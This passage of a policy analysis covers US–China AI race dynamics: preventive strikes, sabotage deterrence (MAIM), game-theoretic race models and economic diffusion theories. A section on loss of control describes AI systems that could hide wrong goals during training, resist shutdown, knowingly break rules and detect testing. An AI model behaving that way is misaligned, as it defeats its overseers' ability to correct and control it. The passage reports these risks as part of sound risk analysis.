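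Nuclear-armed states are already strengthening their forces, though not mainly because of AI. The New START treaty, which limited American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026 without a successor. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) reports that nuclear-armed states are investing in deterrence rather than cooperation. France plans to enlarge its arsenal, and in July China tested a missile over the Pacific for the third time since the 1980s. Larger and better hidden arsenals would strengthen Fearon's conclusion but would also give each country more reason to fear the others.

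### Would a government attack anyway?

Even if Fearon is right about the technology, leaders may not share his view. Mueller argues that stability depends on what decision-makers expect from AI, regardless of what it can do. A government could attack to prevent a first strike that its rival could never have carried out. Miles Brundage, another contributor to the collection, warns that a state in this position may feel an "imperative to strike first." Fearon partly agrees. He thinks a premeditated nuclear attack is unlikely and worries more about a crisis in which each side fears the other will strike first.

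Burdette and Demelash, in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2025), examined which conditions would push states toward preventive war over AGI. According to the newsletter Import AI, which cited the study by its other title, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, the study found that the race makes war more likely if people believe in powerful AI. This creates an awkward choice, according to the newsletter, because telling officials how powerful AI may become could help them prepare but could also persuade them that a rival's laboratory is worth bombing.

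*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes some of the same pattern in RAND exercises where participants advised the US government on how to respond to the development of an AGI. Those who thought the first country to develop AGI would gain a lasting edge wanted a more aggressive response that would require bypassing the government's usual procedures. Players in an exercise risk nothing, so this is weak evidence about what a president would do, but it suggests that officials with the same facts could give very different advice depending on what they think AGI is.

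*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* gives several reasons to expect restraint. Superintelligence is still theoretical, and politicians may dismiss it as science fiction. An attack might not destroy a rival's program. The two leading countries both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either starting a war over computer research that looks harmless. But the article also cites the 1962 Cuban missile crisis, when the United States risked nuclear war to keep Soviet missiles off the island. A government might take a similar risk if it could see that a rival's AI was rapidly improving itself. In a crisis over Taiwan and its chip factories, that decision would be harder to separate from an ordinary war.

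China might also see no reason to attack. Mueller suggests that Chinese leaders could be content to let the Americans reach AGI first, and then to copy the results through espionage and put them to better use. This would fit China's published emphasis on adoption. The United States could then be the more likely attacker, since a country that has AGI may want to stop others from getting it. In Fearon's terms, such a country would attack because it expected its lead to shrink.

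Sarah Kreps, a political scientist who contributed to the same collection, thinks the most dangerous time is the long, uncertain period before AGI exists, when governments might overestimate a rival's progress and act on the mistake. She concludes that faster and more open development could be safer because it would shorten this period. But openness seems least likely when a government believes its rival is close to a decisive advantage, and a government with little time to act may attack before it knows how far its rival has progressed.

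### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes using the incentive to attack as a deterrent. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear strategy. No country would make a bid for superintelligence, because it would expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The rivals would begin with spying and covert tampering, and could escalate to open cyberattacks and finally to physical strikes on data centers.

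Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the threat of sabotage is already realistic. Data centers for frontier AI cost billions of dollars and give off so much heat that companies cannot easily put them underground. Security at most laboratories is lax, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. They want governments to keep sabotage from escalating into war by discussing in advance which activities would provoke which responses, letting each other check what their data centers are doing, and not fortifying projects in ways that look like preparation for a breakout.

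They also stress that MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, whereas a state following MAIM would disrupt a rival's AI project before it succeeded. The closest parallel they offer, the American campaign against Iran's nuclear program, is discouraging. Perry World House judged in November 2026 that American and Israeli efforts to destroy Iran's nuclear facilities and coerce it into giving up the program had not succeeded so far. Iran, unlike the United States or China, could not retaliate with nuclear weapons.

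MAIM also requires governments to know what their rivals are doing. Satellites can spot a large data center but can't show what it is computing. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, including Mueller, warn that poor intelligence could lead a state to attack too early. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that this danger comes from building superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. That is a fair point, but acting on such intelligence as a matter of doctrine makes mistakes more harmful. David Abecassis, another critic, thinks an intelligence recursion might take only days or weeks, too fast for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja cite projections of months to years.

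Even a well-informed saboteur may not manage to stop the work. The American AI industry is large, belongs to several private companies and has spare capacity in many places, so Mueller thinks crippling it by force would take more than a few small strikes. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that AI also advances through better algorithms and hardware, and that sabotaging individual projects would do little to stop this progress. Better algorithms could eventually allow a dangerous project to run in a smaller facility, which would be easier to hide. They also worry that if countries protect their projects well against hackers and saboteurs, missiles would be the only remaining threat, which would make any confrontation far more dangerous.

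Another objection is that a victim may not know who attacked it. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM does not depend on attribution, because the prospect of losing an expensive project is a deterrent whoever causes the loss. That argument holds for deterring the project, but not for keeping the peace after an attack, since a government that cannot identify the saboteur may blame the wrong country. A saboteur that expects to stay anonymous also has less reason to hold back.

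MAIM's red lines are also unclear. The main one is fully autonomous AI research, but coding agents already do much of the engineering at AI companies, and no obvious moment separates heavy assistance from full autonomy. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that deterrence can tolerate some vagueness. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and although they never said how destructive, nobody has taken down the US power grid. The comparison is not very close, because everyone would recognize a national blackout, while engineers inside a laboratory might disagree about whether their research had become autonomous.

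Rehman and colleagues also argue that a country loses the same thing by giving up its project as by having it sabotaged, so it might as well try to finish it. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM might not stop a government determined to race at any cost, but they say it would still force that government to spend heavily on protection and would reveal its intentions to everyone else. They are probably right that states would try to sabotage a rival on the verge of superintelligence. It is much less clear that the threat would stop the project, or that the sabotage would stay limited once it began.

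### Making an attack less attractive

Mueller takes the perspective of the country that might be attacked and describes three ways to avert a preventive strike. Each changes a different part of the attacker's calculation.

He calls the first "protect and preempt." A country can harden its data centers, hide them, defend them and spread the work among them so that losing one doesn't stop it. An attacker that expects to fail has less reason to try. But someone has to pay for these measures in advance, and companies may resist any that slow them down. Partial protection may not help much, since an attacker can target whatever remains exposed. Preempting means destroying the other side's ability to attack before it strikes, which could start the war the policy is supposed to prevent.

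"Threaten and respond" relies on fear of punishment. It works best against large attacks, because nobody could bomb American data centers anonymously and the United States has many ways to retaliate. Small cyberattacks, bribery or the murder of a researcher are harder to deter, because the victim may not be able to prove who was responsible and few people would believe a threat of nuclear war over a corrupted training run. Answering in kind may not frighten the attacker much either, since a country that is losing the race could be happy to see both sides' AI programs damaged.

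The last approach, "reassure and reward," tries to make peace more attractive rather than war less attractive. Mueller recalls that Japan attacked the United States in 1941 partly because its leaders saw no acceptable future in waiting. Chinese leaders who expected to lose everything in a race to AGI might think the same way. The United States could offer joint projects, access to the technology or more openness about its plans. These would work best as a steady flow of benefits that stops if China misbehaves, because a single large promise would raise the commitment problem again. Mueller doubts that such offers would persuade Beijing at present, given how little the two governments trust each other.

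A country cannot pursue all of these fully at once. MAIM depends on AI projects remaining vulnerable, whereas protection is meant to remove that vulnerability. Sharing technology may calm a rival but can also make it more capable of attacking. Mueller therefore favors measures that help in one way without doing much harm in another, such as better methods of tracing cyberattacks and spare capacity that lets an AI program recover from a loss.

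Other proposals move further from threats. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes replacing MAIM with mutual restraint, assurance and resilience. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend that the United States concentrate on getting through the arrival of AGI without a disaster, rather than on winning the race or slowing it down. Their plan includes a more resilient AI industry and defenses against new AI-enabled weapons. The plan would be useful whether or not AGI turns out to be decisive, though China could still feel threatened by an American AI industry that was far ahead and well protected.

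Mueller's easiest recommendation to follow is that the leading country should not exaggerate what AGI will do for its military power. The White House has done nearly the opposite by making unchallenged technological dominance its stated goal. Even a more cautious administration would struggle to change the impression abroad, because AI companies have a strong incentive to tell investors that their products will transform the world, and Chinese officials can read those statements.

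## Models of racing when speed costs safety

A government that hurries to stay ahead in AI may cause an accident that harms its rival as much as itself. The worst would be losing control of a very capable system. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can help show when that shared danger would stop two rivals from racing. The answer depends on a few numbers nobody knows, so the models are most useful for finding out which disagreements matter.

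### One set of payoffs, three games

Suppose two states each choose between racing to build a powerful AI and holding back. If both hold back, each gets a payoff of 4. If only one races, it gets 10 and the other gets −10. If both race, they tie and each gets 0. A disaster gives both −100, whoever causes it. The table shows one state's expected payoff.

| Chance of disaster if one races / if both race | Both hold back | It races alone | It holds back alone | Both race | Resulting game |
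|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% / 0% | 4 | 10 | −10 | 0 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 10% / 15% | 4 | −1 | −19 | −15 | Stag hunt |
| 10% / 20% | 4 | −1 | −19 | −20 | Restraint is always best |

If racing carries no risk of disaster, each state does better by racing whatever its rival does (10 rather than 4 if the rival holds back, and 0 rather than −10 if the rival races), although both would prefer mutual restraint to a race. *Against racing to AGI* points out that the case for racing usually assumes a game of this kind.

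A 10 percent risk changes the value of racing alone to 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1, which is worse than the 4 from mutual restraint. But a state that expects its rival to race will still race, because racing then yields −15 and holding back yields −19. Its choice now depends on how much it trusts its rival, and with these numbers it should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is above 44 percent.

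If two racers bring the risk to 20 percent, a government does best to hold back even if its rival races. The choice depends less on the total risk than on how much the second racer adds to it. Suppose one racer alone created a 30 percent risk and two created 35 percent. Joining the race would then be worth −35 and staying out −37. A government could therefore believe the race was very likely to end in disaster and still join it.

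### How much safety to give up

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which each team chooses how careful to be. A team has a random capability c between 0 and µ and picks a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to every other team, where e is the enmity between teams. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

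If no team knows any capability, even its own, all of them choose the same safety level s, and each of the n teams wins with probability 1/n. A small cut in safety raises a team's chance of winning in proportion to 1/µ, and winning is worth s × e more than losing. The cut also adds risk in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. These effects balance when se/µ = 1/n, so teams choose s = µ/(en), up to a maximum of 1. For two teams with e = 1 and µ = 1, safety is 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. A larger µ makes the race safer because the outcome then depends more on capability and less on cutting safety.

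The formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity (e) | Range of skill (µ) | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Enmity and extra teams add danger, and so, more surprisingly, does information. A team that discovers it is weak cuts corners to compensate. When all capabilities are public, the leader instead cuts corners to stay ahead of the runner-up. At full enmity, a leader that is 0.3 ahead can choose a safety level of at most 0.3, because a rival that takes no precautions would beat it at any higher level. This leaves a 70 percent chance of disaster. A leader that is at least 1 ahead takes no risk, but many races are closer than that.

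The last row of the table is an exception. When enmity is moderate, a leader needs only a modest lead to be completely safe, and making everyone's capability public can be better than each team knowing only its own.

The United States and China publish many of their models' test scores, so they are closest to the last column. Their measured gap of several months could be too small for the leader to feel safe. Teams in this model can respond to a close rival only by cutting safety, but real governments can also try to reduce enmity. Armstrong and colleagues suggest doing this through joint projects and shared technology. They warn that secrecy, which might keep a race calmer, can make trust harder to build.

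### The dangerous laggard

In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) model two states that gradually learn about a technology and decide in each period whether to wait or deploy it, and in how powerful a version. The most powerful version a state can build gives it the best chance of winning but is also the most likely to cause a disaster, which both states consider worse than losing. A state that waits long enough masters the technology and can use it safely, unless its rival has won by then.

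In this model, making a technology somewhat safer can make a disaster more likely. In one example with low enmity, neither state uses the most powerful version if its risk of disaster is above about 20 percent, but both use it whenever they can if the risk is below about 17 percent. Research that reduced the risk from 25 to 15 percent would therefore make the world more dangerous. Safety research is more likely to help when enmity is high, because the states may be willing to use the most powerful version even when its risk is high.

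Stafford and colleagues also find that a close race can be safer than one with a clear leader. If enmity is high and the laggard's older technology has a decent chance of working, the laggard gambles on it, though it could get the same performance at less risk if it caught up. If enmity is moderate, or the laggard is too far behind to have much chance, it waits, and the danger rises if it catches up.

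This complicates the argument for American chip controls, which are meant to keep China behind. China has strong models and trails by about half a year, so it could gamble on safety to catch up. But it would do so only if its leaders thought losing the race was nearly as bad as a disaster, and their public behavior does not suggest that they do.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested how people behave in such races. Pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe development was faster and paid more immediately, but its risk built up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. Fear of falling behind, the opponent's behavior and a player's own early choices all encouraged unsafe development, and attitudes to risk alone could not explain it. However, the risk fell only on the player who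 took it, so the experiment doesn't show how people act when their haste endangers both sides.

### Seeing a rival stop

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if all his competitors paused too. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, also preferred that but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model this problem in *Racing to Ruin* and note that their model may also apply to states. In the model, two firms develop a technology until they decide to stop for good. The risk of disaster depends on how far the leader has gone, and it ends when both firms stop. Until a disaster, both keep earning money from what they have already built.

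If one firm has stopped, the other will continue only while the percentage gain in its profits is larger than the risk of disaster. For example, if another year of work would raise its profits by 8 percent, it will accept a risk of up to about 8 percent that year. The same limit holds while both firms are active if each can see immediately when the other stops. A firm that stops at the limit knows that its rival will notice and, as the only firm still working, will want to stop too.

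If news of a stop arrives too slowly, both firms may keep racing until disaster strikes. Distrust can have the same effect. If two rational firms each suspect strongly enough that the other is the kind that never stops, the race always ends in disaster. Faster monitoring usually helps, but it can backfire when trust is moderate, because each firm is tempted to wait for the other to stop first if it expects to find out quickly.

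Fudenberg and Koh model a different kind of information from Armstrong and colleagues, which is why they seem to disagree about whether information makes a race safer. A leader that learns a rival is close behind has a reason to cut corners on safety, but if it learns that the rival has stopped, it has a reason to stop too. Public test scores show how close rivals are but reveal very little about whether they have stopped.

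### Is a faster race safer?

In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage disagree about how fast AI should be developed. Kreps favors faster and more open development to shorten the uncertain period before AGI. She compares that period to 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union knew little about each other's capabilities and went through repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She also expects AGI to help once it exists, for example by predicting how a rival would interpret a blockade or sanctions.

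Brundage thinks speed itself is the problem. He expects AI to do nearly every valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all have safety policies that allow them to relax their safeguards if competitors do. Companies used to hold some models back for many months before release, but by 2025 outside testers often had only days or weeks. Brundage accepts that this is partly because companies have become more efficient at safety work, but he notes that they still release models with problems they could easily have found. For example, OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o because it flattered users.

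Kreps and Brundage worry mostly about different disasters. Kreps fears that governments will misjudge each other and go to war, while Brundage also fears faulty systems, terrorists with AI-designed weapons, and battles between automated forces that escalate before anyone can intervene. A faster race could reduce the risk of misjudgment but increase these other risks. Kreps also assumes that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away, so a faster race could shorten a long period of uncertainty. If Brundage's shorter forecast is right, going faster would gain little.

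Kreps's argument depends on openness as well as speed. She assumes that governments can see each other's test results and roughly how much computing power each side uses. That information might prevent a war over an imaginary breakthrough, but in *Racing to the Precipice* the same kind of information makes teams cut corners. She acknowledges that a state might gain by keeping secrets while its rival is open. OpenAI's silence about how it built o1 suggests that competition already makes developers less open, which supports Brundage's argument. Kreps's case would be stronger if governments and companies also disclosed their safety practices and any decision to slow down.

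### Loss of control as a shared risk

Matthew Rendall, Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Leonard Dung argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that theories of arms races leave out the most serious danger of racing to superintelligence, which is that both states could lose control to the AI they are building. These theories cover the risks that a state may lose the race or that the race may lead to war. In Richardson's model, for instance, an arsenal costs money and provokes the rival, but it never acts on its own.

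Developers train AI systems by rewarding the behavior they want, without knowing which goals produce that behavior. A system with the wrong goals might behave well in training and differently afterwards. It might also resist being shut down, because almost any goal is easier to achieve with more power and more time. Rendall and colleagues cite OpenAI's and AISI's reports on security incidents in 2026 as evidence that AI systems already knowingly break rules. They also note that advanced models can often tell when people are testing them. None of this establishes that a superintelligence would escape control, and they quote Rose Hadshar, who found it hard in a 2023 review to be extremely confident either way.

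Racing raises the risk because it leaves less time, money and staff for safety research and makes it harder for American and Chinese researchers to work together. It also encourages secrecy, so the public has less chance to object. If several states are racing, the least careful one may determine what happens to all of them.

Earlier arms races also created shared dangers. In 1942, American physicists worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and some concern remained when they tested the bomb three years later. False alarms during the Cold War could have destroyed both superpowers. Unlike a nuclear weapon, however, a superintelligence could have its own goals and work against the people trying to secure it, so completing one could cause a disaster even if no government decided to use it.

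Some people think this danger is a reason to race. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a country with a comfortable lead could use part of it to work on safety. *Racing to the Precipice* partly supports him, since in its model a leader who is far enough ahead takes no risk. But the plan would work only if the United States had a large lead, its government was willing to give some of it up, and China didn't attack in the meantime. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the Trump administration cares enough about alignment to slow down.

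They would rather see countries share safety research, because no state benefits when a rival loses control of its AI. The United States set a precedent in the Cold War when it gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, which prevent the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. The model in *Safety Not Guaranteed* suggests caution, because a partial improvement in safety could persuade a state to deploy something it had been afraid to use. That is less of a concern between bitter rivals, so sharing safety research probably makes more sense for the United States and China than for two states on better terms.

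### Can a race defeat its own purpose?

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues against racing from the same assumptions used to justify it. It assumes that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and care above all about survival.

If the first country to develop advanced AI would gain a decisive advantage, a rival has good reason to attack the project before it succeeds. The rival could instead keep up by stealing the research, so protecting that research better gives the rival more reason to use force. The same assumptions make loss of control more likely. A system that could defeat any foreign army could also defeat the army of the country that owns it. That country would also have less time to learn how to control the system, because an advantage is decisive only if AI improves too fast for others to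 catch up.

Katzke and Futerman add that an American victory could end the democracy it was meant to protect. A company, project leader or group of officials in charge of such a system could overpower the rest of the United States.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race to build superintelligence is a stag hunt rather than a prisoner's dilemma. But in a stag hunt, racing out of mutual distrust is also a stable outcome, and one of their examples shows why. Suppose the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. If it holds back, it sees a 20 percent chance that China will build it, which it considers as bad as losing control. The United States will go ahead, and would hold back only if it thought the chance of China building it was below 10 percent. Katzke and Futerman think that even imperfect inspections could provide enough trust, because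 both sides have so much to lose.

Katzke and Futerman's argument works best against people who want superintelligence for military dominance. An official who expects AI to bring an ordinary economic advantage can reject the assumption that it would give one country a decisive lead and still want to move quickly. Katzke and Futerman accept that a country can seek a general lead in technology without racing to superintelligence. In practice, though, the two are hard to separate, because companies can use the same chips and research for both.

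### When a pause serves self-interest

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, calculate how bad losing control would have to be for a selfish state to prefer a pause. Each of two states either races, with a 15 percent chance of catastrophe if it wins, or pauses, which is slower but carries no such risk. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. A catastrophe does harm C to both states. The greater the technological uncertainty, σ, the less the result depends on which state is ahead or moving faster.

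If the states are equally capable, a state pauses when its rival pauses if

C ≥ ½ × (W/0.15) × (1 − exp(−0.15/σ)) − 1

It pauses even when its rival races if

C ≥ ½ × (0.85W/0.15) × (exp(0.15/σ) − 1) − 1

With W = 1 and σ = 0.1, these thresholds are about 1.6 and 8.9. Both states race below the first, face a stag hunt between the two, and pause above the second. A state will pause whatever its rival does only if it thinks losing control would be more than about nine times as bad as winning would be good. Many people would consider human extinction much worse than that.

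Conditions that make winning less valuable or less predictable also favor a pause. Reducing W to 0.7 lowers the thresholds to about 0.8 and 5.9. Raising σ to 0.2 instead lowers them to about 0.8 and 2.2, because racing then improves a state's chances less.

An unequal race can end with only one state pausing. Suppose one state would win 88 percent of the time if both made the same choice. With W = 1, σ = 0.1 and C between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses whatever its rival does, since it will probably win anyway. The laggard races because racing gives it the best chance of catching up. It resembles the frustrated laggard in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, except that here the leader's caution doesn't persuade the laggard to be careful.

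In Roussel and colleagues' model of a "moratorium", both states pause, but one of them still builds superintelligence first, and does so safely. The model therefore compares careful development with hasty development. A real ban would leave both states without superintelligence, and its payoffs might be quite different. The model also assumes that a pause removes all risk, which may make pausing look better than it is.

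They argue that the perceived harm from losing control is growing, and they cite opinion polls, open letters by scientists, and the declaration on AI risks that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023. Most of this evidence predates the current American administration, and in a January 2026 memorandum Hegseth put the risks of delay above those of imperfect alignment. Two of the seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. Their calculation shows that a pause could be rational for a selfish government, but the evidence that governments are close to that point is weak.

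### What the models leave out

Most of these models treat each country as a single player. The United States has three leading companies and China has dozens of developers, so a company could face pressure to cut corners even if the two governments trusted each other. Governments also have rivals at home. Roussel and colleagues point out that an American president faces a four-year election cycle, which may reward decisions that are bad for the country in the long run.

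States may also disagree about the danger. In the stag hunt at the start of this section, both believed that the risk was 10 percent with one racer and 15 percent with two. Suppose China still believes this, but American leaders put the risks at 2 and 3 percent. For the United States, racing alone is now worth 7.8, compared with 4 for mutual restraint, and racing is also better if China races. China can work this out and will race too, although it expects −15 from doing so. A single government that is confident the risk is low can therefore start a race that the other considers disastrous, and goodwill will not stop it unless the two first agree about the risk.

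Restraint can be easier when the game is repeated. In a repeated version of the earlier prisoner's dilemma with no disaster risk, a state that cheats might get 10 once and then 0 in every later round, because its rival never trusts it again. Honest restraint would bring 4 every round. Cheating then gains the state nothing if each round is worth at least 60 percent as much to it as the one before. But this holds only if there is always another round. A state that expected to win a decisive advantage would have no reason to fear retaliation.

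The length of the race matters too. *To regulate or not* (2019) models AI development as a series of steps in which careful developers pay an extra cost and move more slowly. In a ten-step race, a careless developer working one and a half times as fast would finish in about seven rounds, while a careful one would need ten. A longer race would give the careful developer more time to notice that it was falling behind and then either negotiate or become careless itself.

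Finally, the technology behind an AI lead tends to leak. If competitors can soon copy whatever the winner has built, winning might be worth only 3 instead of 10, and losing −3 instead of −10. The prisoner's dilemma then becomes a stag hunt even without any risk of disaster, because mutual restraint is worth 4 and winning only 3. Leaks weaken the motive to race, but they also spread dangerous technology. Most of the models end when someone wins, whereas a real loser could keep working with what it had copied. Even if a careful winner built superintelligence safely, a less careful rival might lose control of its own version a few months later.

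## Economic theories of technology leadership and supply control

AI may change the balance of power between the United States and China mainly by making factories, offices and laboratories more productive. A country could outgrow its rival by making better use of AI. It could also hold the rival back by controlling something the rival needs, such as chips. Separate theories cover these two possibilities, and they sometimes imply opposite policies.

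### Inventing first or spreading fastest

According to leading-sector theory, whose best-known version comes from political scientists George Modelski and William Thompson, a few new industries in each era grow much faster than the rest of the economy. The country that pioneers them is the only supplier for a while, so it earns monopoly profits and can spend part of them on military power. Its advantage fades once the industries mature and rivals learn to copy them.

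In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Jeffrey Ding argues that the technologies that shift power are general-purpose ones, which pay off only after decades of adaptation in many industries. Several countries usually have access to the invention, and the one with the most people who can put it to work gains the most. Ding means ordinary engineers with common training who move easily between colleges and companies, rather than a few brilliant scientists.

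A country that adopts AI widely could gain more than the country with the best model. Suppose the best model raises the output of each worker who uses it by 10 percent, and a model half a year older raises it by 9 percent. If 20 percent of workers in the leading country use the best model, its total output rises by 2 percent. If 35 percent of workers in a rival country use the older model, its output rises by 3.15 percent. But if the older model raised each user's output by only 5 percent, the rival would gain just 1.75 percent, less than the leader. The outcome depends on how much more a model that is a few months newer raises output in practice, which nobody has measured well.

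### Three industrial revolutions

Ding tests the theories on three industrial revolutions. In the first, from about 1780 to 1840, Britain pulled ahead of France and the Netherlands. Leading-sector theorists credit its dominance of cotton and iron. Ding points out that France had excellent scientists and many inventions of its own, and that British productivity rose slowly until machines had spread through many trades. He thinks Britain succeeded because it had many mechanics who could build, adapt and repair machinery. This case can't show which theory is right, because Britain led both in the new industries and in spreading the machines.

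The United States overtook Britain during the second industrial revolution, between 1870 and 1914. Germany dominated chemicals, the era's most scientific industry, and made more than four-fifths of the world's synthetic dyes by 1913. American science was weaker than Europe's, but American factories adopted machine tools that cut interchangeable parts, and the method spread from guns to sewing machines, bicycles and cars. Ding gives much of the credit to engineering colleges and to common standards, including one for screw threads. A leading-sector theorist could answer that American companies were also ahead in steel and later in cars.

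The computer revolution is Ding's strongest case, because many Americans in the late 1980s expected Japan to become the leading economy, and it did not. Japanese companies by then made most of the world's memory chips and dominated consumer electronics. Ding argues that American businesses spread computers through the economy faster, helped by universities that trained far more software engineers. However, Japan's financial crash also hurt it, and American companies led in microprocessors and software, which were leading sectors too.

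Ding's theory fits the three cases better overall, especially their timing. But three cases are few, and he used hindsight to identify the important general-purpose technology in each one.

Officials who accept leading-sector theory would back frontier companies, guard their secrets and deny rivals the inputs they need. Those who agree with Ding would spend more on technical colleges, standards and help for ordinary businesses, and would worry less about where a model came from. The two groups would disagree most when the cheapest useful technology is foreign, a situation American companies now face.

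### Who is spreading AI faster?

Ding has argued that people overrate China because they look at its inventions and overlook how slowly it spreads new technology. Many observers assume the reverse, that the United States invents and China adopts. CSIS compared surveys by the software company SAS, the consultancy McKinsey and Microsoft, and their results conflict.

| Measure | United States | China |
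|---|---|---|
| Organizations using generative AI (SAS, July 2024) | 65% | 83% |
| Respondents reporting AI use (McKinsey, March 2025) | 57% (North America) | 56% (Greater China) |
| Working-age people using AI (Microsoft, November 2025) | 26.3% | 15.4% |
| Factory robots in operation, 2024 | 393,700 | 2,027,200 |

The results depend on whom the researchers ask and what they count as use. Even within the United States, *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that about 18 percent of firms had adopted AI by the end of 2025, while about 41 percent of individuals said they used generative AI for work. The figures differ partly because many employees use AI whether or not their employer has a policy on it, and partly because surveys of firms count a small shop the same as a bank. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026)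 reports that the share of businesses using AI stayed between 17 and 20 percent from December 2025 to May 2026. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) puts the share at about a quarter by December.

Chinese official figures look higher. Yicai Global's *China's AI Users Top 700 Million as Adoption Rate Exceeds 50%* (2026) cites a government internet report that counted more than 700 million generative AI users in the first half of the year. According to the same report, over 30 percent of larger manufacturers had adopted AI by June. That figure is not directly comparable to the American 18 percent, because the American figure includes very small firms, which use AI less.

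The user counts are even harder to reconcile. Microsoft's November 2025 estimate implies about 150 million Chinese users, less than a quarter of the official count a few months later. Microsoft bases its estimate largely on activity on its own products, so it may miss many users in a country where people mostly use Chinese apps. The official count may include people who tried a chatbot once.

Company surveys have similar problems. Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026) cites a KPMG survey in which 81 percent of Chinese enterprises had deployed AI agents in their IT departments, compared with 69 percent worldwide, but gives no separate American figure. It also cites a survey co-run by a recruitment website in which 97.5 percent of professionals used AI at least weekly. People who answer a recruitment website's survey about AI are probably not typical Chinese workers.

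China's lead in factory robots is too large to be a quirk of survey design. The United States also has a large lead in cloud computing, where Google, Microsoft and Amazon hold more than half of the world market. CSIS thinks China's low use of cloud services will make AI harder to install and update there. China may therefore spread AI faster through factories, and the United States faster through offices. Ding's theory doesn't specify which would matter more.

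High AI adoption alone does not make a country powerful. In the second quarter of 2026, the United States ranked 21st in the world, with 33.0 percent of working-age people using AI, according to Microsoft figures reported in *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026) on the Chinese technology site IT之家. The United Arab Emirates ranked first with 70.1 percent and Singapore second with 64.3 percent. Ding's theory is about countries that are already large, where small differences in productivity add up to a lot of money and weapons.

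### American companies on Chinese models

American companies increasingly use open-weight AI models from China. The Republican-chaired House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and House China committee investigated Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*, reports the committees' finding that both startups and large companies choose these models because they are cheap, capable and easy to customize.

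U.S. companies' use of Chinese AI models is substantial. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), Airbnb runs versions of Alibaba's Qwen models, which each day help it handle about 80,000 exchanges with guests and hosts and summarize some 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models. Neither company has paid a Chinese developer, so sales figures would not include this use.

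The chairmen compare Chinese open-weight models to Huawei equipment, which small American phone companies bought because it was affordable. Congress later set up a $5 billion program to remove it. The chairmen recommend building an American open-weight alternative and barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. Their reasoning, which is close to leading-sector theory, is that if Chinese developers capture the market now, while state support covers their losses, they can raise prices later. The chairmen say some new licenses already require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements.

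Under Ding's theory, much of this is good for the United States. American companies get useful AI almost for free, while Chinese investors and taxpayers pay for its development. The danger is also smaller than with Huawei in one respect, because a company that has downloaded a model can keep running it even if Beijing forbids new exports. DoorDash estimated that replacing one embedded model would take six months, which would be inconvenient but not a national emergency. A stronger objection is that a Chinese model might contain hidden flaws that ordinary tests don't find, and running it on servers in America, as Airbnb does, would not remove them.

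### How quickly a lead leaks

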